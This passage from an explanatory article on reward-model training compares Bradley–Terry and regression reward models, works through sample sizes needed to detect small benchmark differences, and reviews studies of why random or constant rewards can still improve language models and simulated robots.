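| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
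| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference:

$$\ell = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

A pair marked "much better" then counts as much as three pairs marked "slightly better". Unlike a margin, the weight doesn't require the scores to differ by any particular amount.

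Regression beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 1.5 points, but the weighted version by only 0.3. Ratings and preference strengths both record how much better one answer is, so most of regression's advantage may come from that extra information rather than regression itself. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model was also the best of the five at reasoning, and would beat regression overall if RewardBench gave more weight to reasoning and less to safety and difficult chat.

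Combining preferences with ratings gave the best result in the table. Preferences contain information that ratings miss. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one answer.

Wang's team also had annotators explain their choices, and trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better answer. The written reasons didn't help in this experiment, since that model scored 88.1 and a version that named the better answer without explaining scored 90.0. Both did worse than every method in the table.

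### How many pairs does a one-point difference need?

Small differences between reward models are hard to detect. Suppose one model has a true pairwise accuracy of 70% and another 71%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If each model has its own test pairs, the number needed per model is

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7.85\times\frac{0.42}{0.01^2}\approx 33{,}000$$

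The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The difference is squared, so detecting half a point takes four times as many pairs as detecting one point.

Testing both models on the same pairs is usually much cheaper. Pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate the models. Only the share d that exactly one of them gets right matters, and the formula becomes

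$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If d is 10%, about 7,900 pairs are enough, and if d is 20%, about 15,700. If the two models' errors are unrelated, d is about 42% and 33,000 pairs are again needed, although both models can now be scored on the same pairs.

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks. If two reward models differed on 5% of them, and every task counted equally, the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.1 points. Regression's 1.5-point lead over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model could therefore be real, but an 80% chance of detecting its 0.3-point lead over the weighted version would require about 44,000 tasks. For TDRM's 2.2-point lead, the same chance would require about 1,600 problems if results differed on 10% of them, and MATH-500 has only 500.

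More test pairs can't remove the variation between training runs. Huang's largest reward model varied by 0.4 points from seed to seed. The difference between two such models, trained once each, would have a standard deviation of almost 0.6 points, so a one-point lead would be less than two standard deviations. Training each model four times and averaging the results would halve that standard deviation.

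### Gains from random rewards

A policy can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards went to correct answers.

According to Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the claims in this paper and others, rewarding incorrect answers gained 24.6 points and rewarding the right format gained 16.4. They argue that many reported gains look large because the starting scores are too low. They say that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, neither of which requires training. In the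 TDRM experiments, a new prompt template alone accounted for nearly half of the largest claimed gain.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards would seem to cancel out, since they raise the probability of good and bad answers equally often. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 gets no further credit once it reaches 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the ceiling would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, so the model becomes more likely to produce what it already tended to produce.

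Qwen often writes code as part of its reasoning, a useful habit because answers with code tend to be right. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to more than 90% during training. A model with less useful habits would gain nothing from following them more closely.

Other researchers dispute the role of clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how varied its answers are. On this account, stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. The paper's training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so it concludes that the model hadn't seen them. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since such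 lists can be incomplete.

### Memory or ability?

The gains could also come from memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them mainly to test problems that leaked into Qwen's training data. To test for such leaks, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, gave a model the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This result is hard to explain without memorisation.

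*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and claims to find particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This could also happen if the model had become better at using its abilities, so the method can't distinguish that improvement from memorisation.

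Wu's team instead tested the models on tasks that they could not complete from memory. One was Operation, a part of a reasoning test called KOR-Bench. Neither model could reproduce a single Operation problem from its opening. Another was BBH, a collection of problems that require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before training and after training with each reward:

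| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 |

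Correct rewards helped in all six cases. Random rewards helped Qwen in mathematics and both models on Operation, but hurt performance in the other three cases. Since the models hadn't memorised Operation, leaked problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Leaks may still have increased Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues think that bad rewards help when a model can already do the task, which they measure by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a model usually fails on its first try but often succeeds within several, training can make it more reliable. The results fit this idea only roughly. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 10.2 on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the team classed as unfamiliar. On another part of KOR-Bench, which they classed as familiar, rewards for wrong answers lowered Qwen's score from 17.2 to 12.8.

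The Operation scores all come in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests the test has 250 questions. The standard error of one score would then be about 3 points. Qwen's gain of 26.4 points from random rewards is far too large to be due to chance, while Llama's gain of 8.8 points is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

Some training without correct answers did better than random rewards. When Wu's team trained Qwen only to be more certain of its own answers, it reached 70.8 on MATH-500, almost the same as with correct rewards. On SynLogic, this training left Qwen's score at 1.5, while correct rewards raised it to 42.6. Researchers who tested only Qwen on MATH-500 could have concluded that correct rewards were unnecessary.

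On MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 30.2 points and training with random rewards raised it by 16.7, so only 13.5 points of the gain depended on rewarding correct answers. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control for testing a new reward model. The TDRM experiments used mostly Qwen-based models but did not include this control.

### Average runs and best runs

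In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when a model starts to benefit from random rewards. They used OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. They tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain any gains.

Early copies of the model gained almost nothing from correct or random rewards. At the end of the main training stage, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The developers then continued training on selected, more task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of this text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

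Few of the runs ended near that average. Four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5%. If that average is right, the other four must have averaged about 8% to 17%, close to where they started. The gain was also inconsistent across 12 copies from this later stage. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

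Mao's team then asked whether the later copy gained more because it wrote better answers or because it learned more from a given answer. They trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. But one run of the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80%, and its other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, less than the earlier copy's 0.6.

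The comparison is more convincing when the later copy wrote the answers. In that case, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier copy, and no single run can explain the gap.

In another test, the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction apparently led the model to produce mathematical reasoning even without a problem to solve, and random rewards sometimes reinforced that reasoning.

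Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. But several of their results come from the best run in a group, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole training runs. Picking that run requires the correct answers, so a developer without them should expect a result closer to the average.

### Constant rewards in simulated control

In simulated control, even a constant reward can train a good policy if failure ends the episode. Suppose a robot balances a pole for up to 500 steps and the episode stops when the pole falls. A reward model that learned nothing might score every state 1. The robot then earns 500 for balancing to the end and 20 for dropping the pole after 20 steps, so it learns to balance. This model would do no better than chance at predicting preferences between clips of equal length.

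If every episode lasted 500 steps, a constant reward of 1 per step would give every policy a total of 500, and the robot would learn nothing. If a simulated walker's episode ends when it falls, a constant reward teaches it to stay upright but gives it no reason to walk forward.

A run with a constant reward would show how much of a method's score comes from the rule for ending episodes. A run with random rewards is also worth adding, because noise can help a robot explore. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that researchers in older areas of reinforcement learning have used uninformative rewards to encourage exploration.

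A new method also needs to be compared with strong competitors. KnightCap's gain looks smaller against hand-coded weights than against the stripped-down program it started from. On Metcalf's four-legged walker, a competing method beat both new versions.
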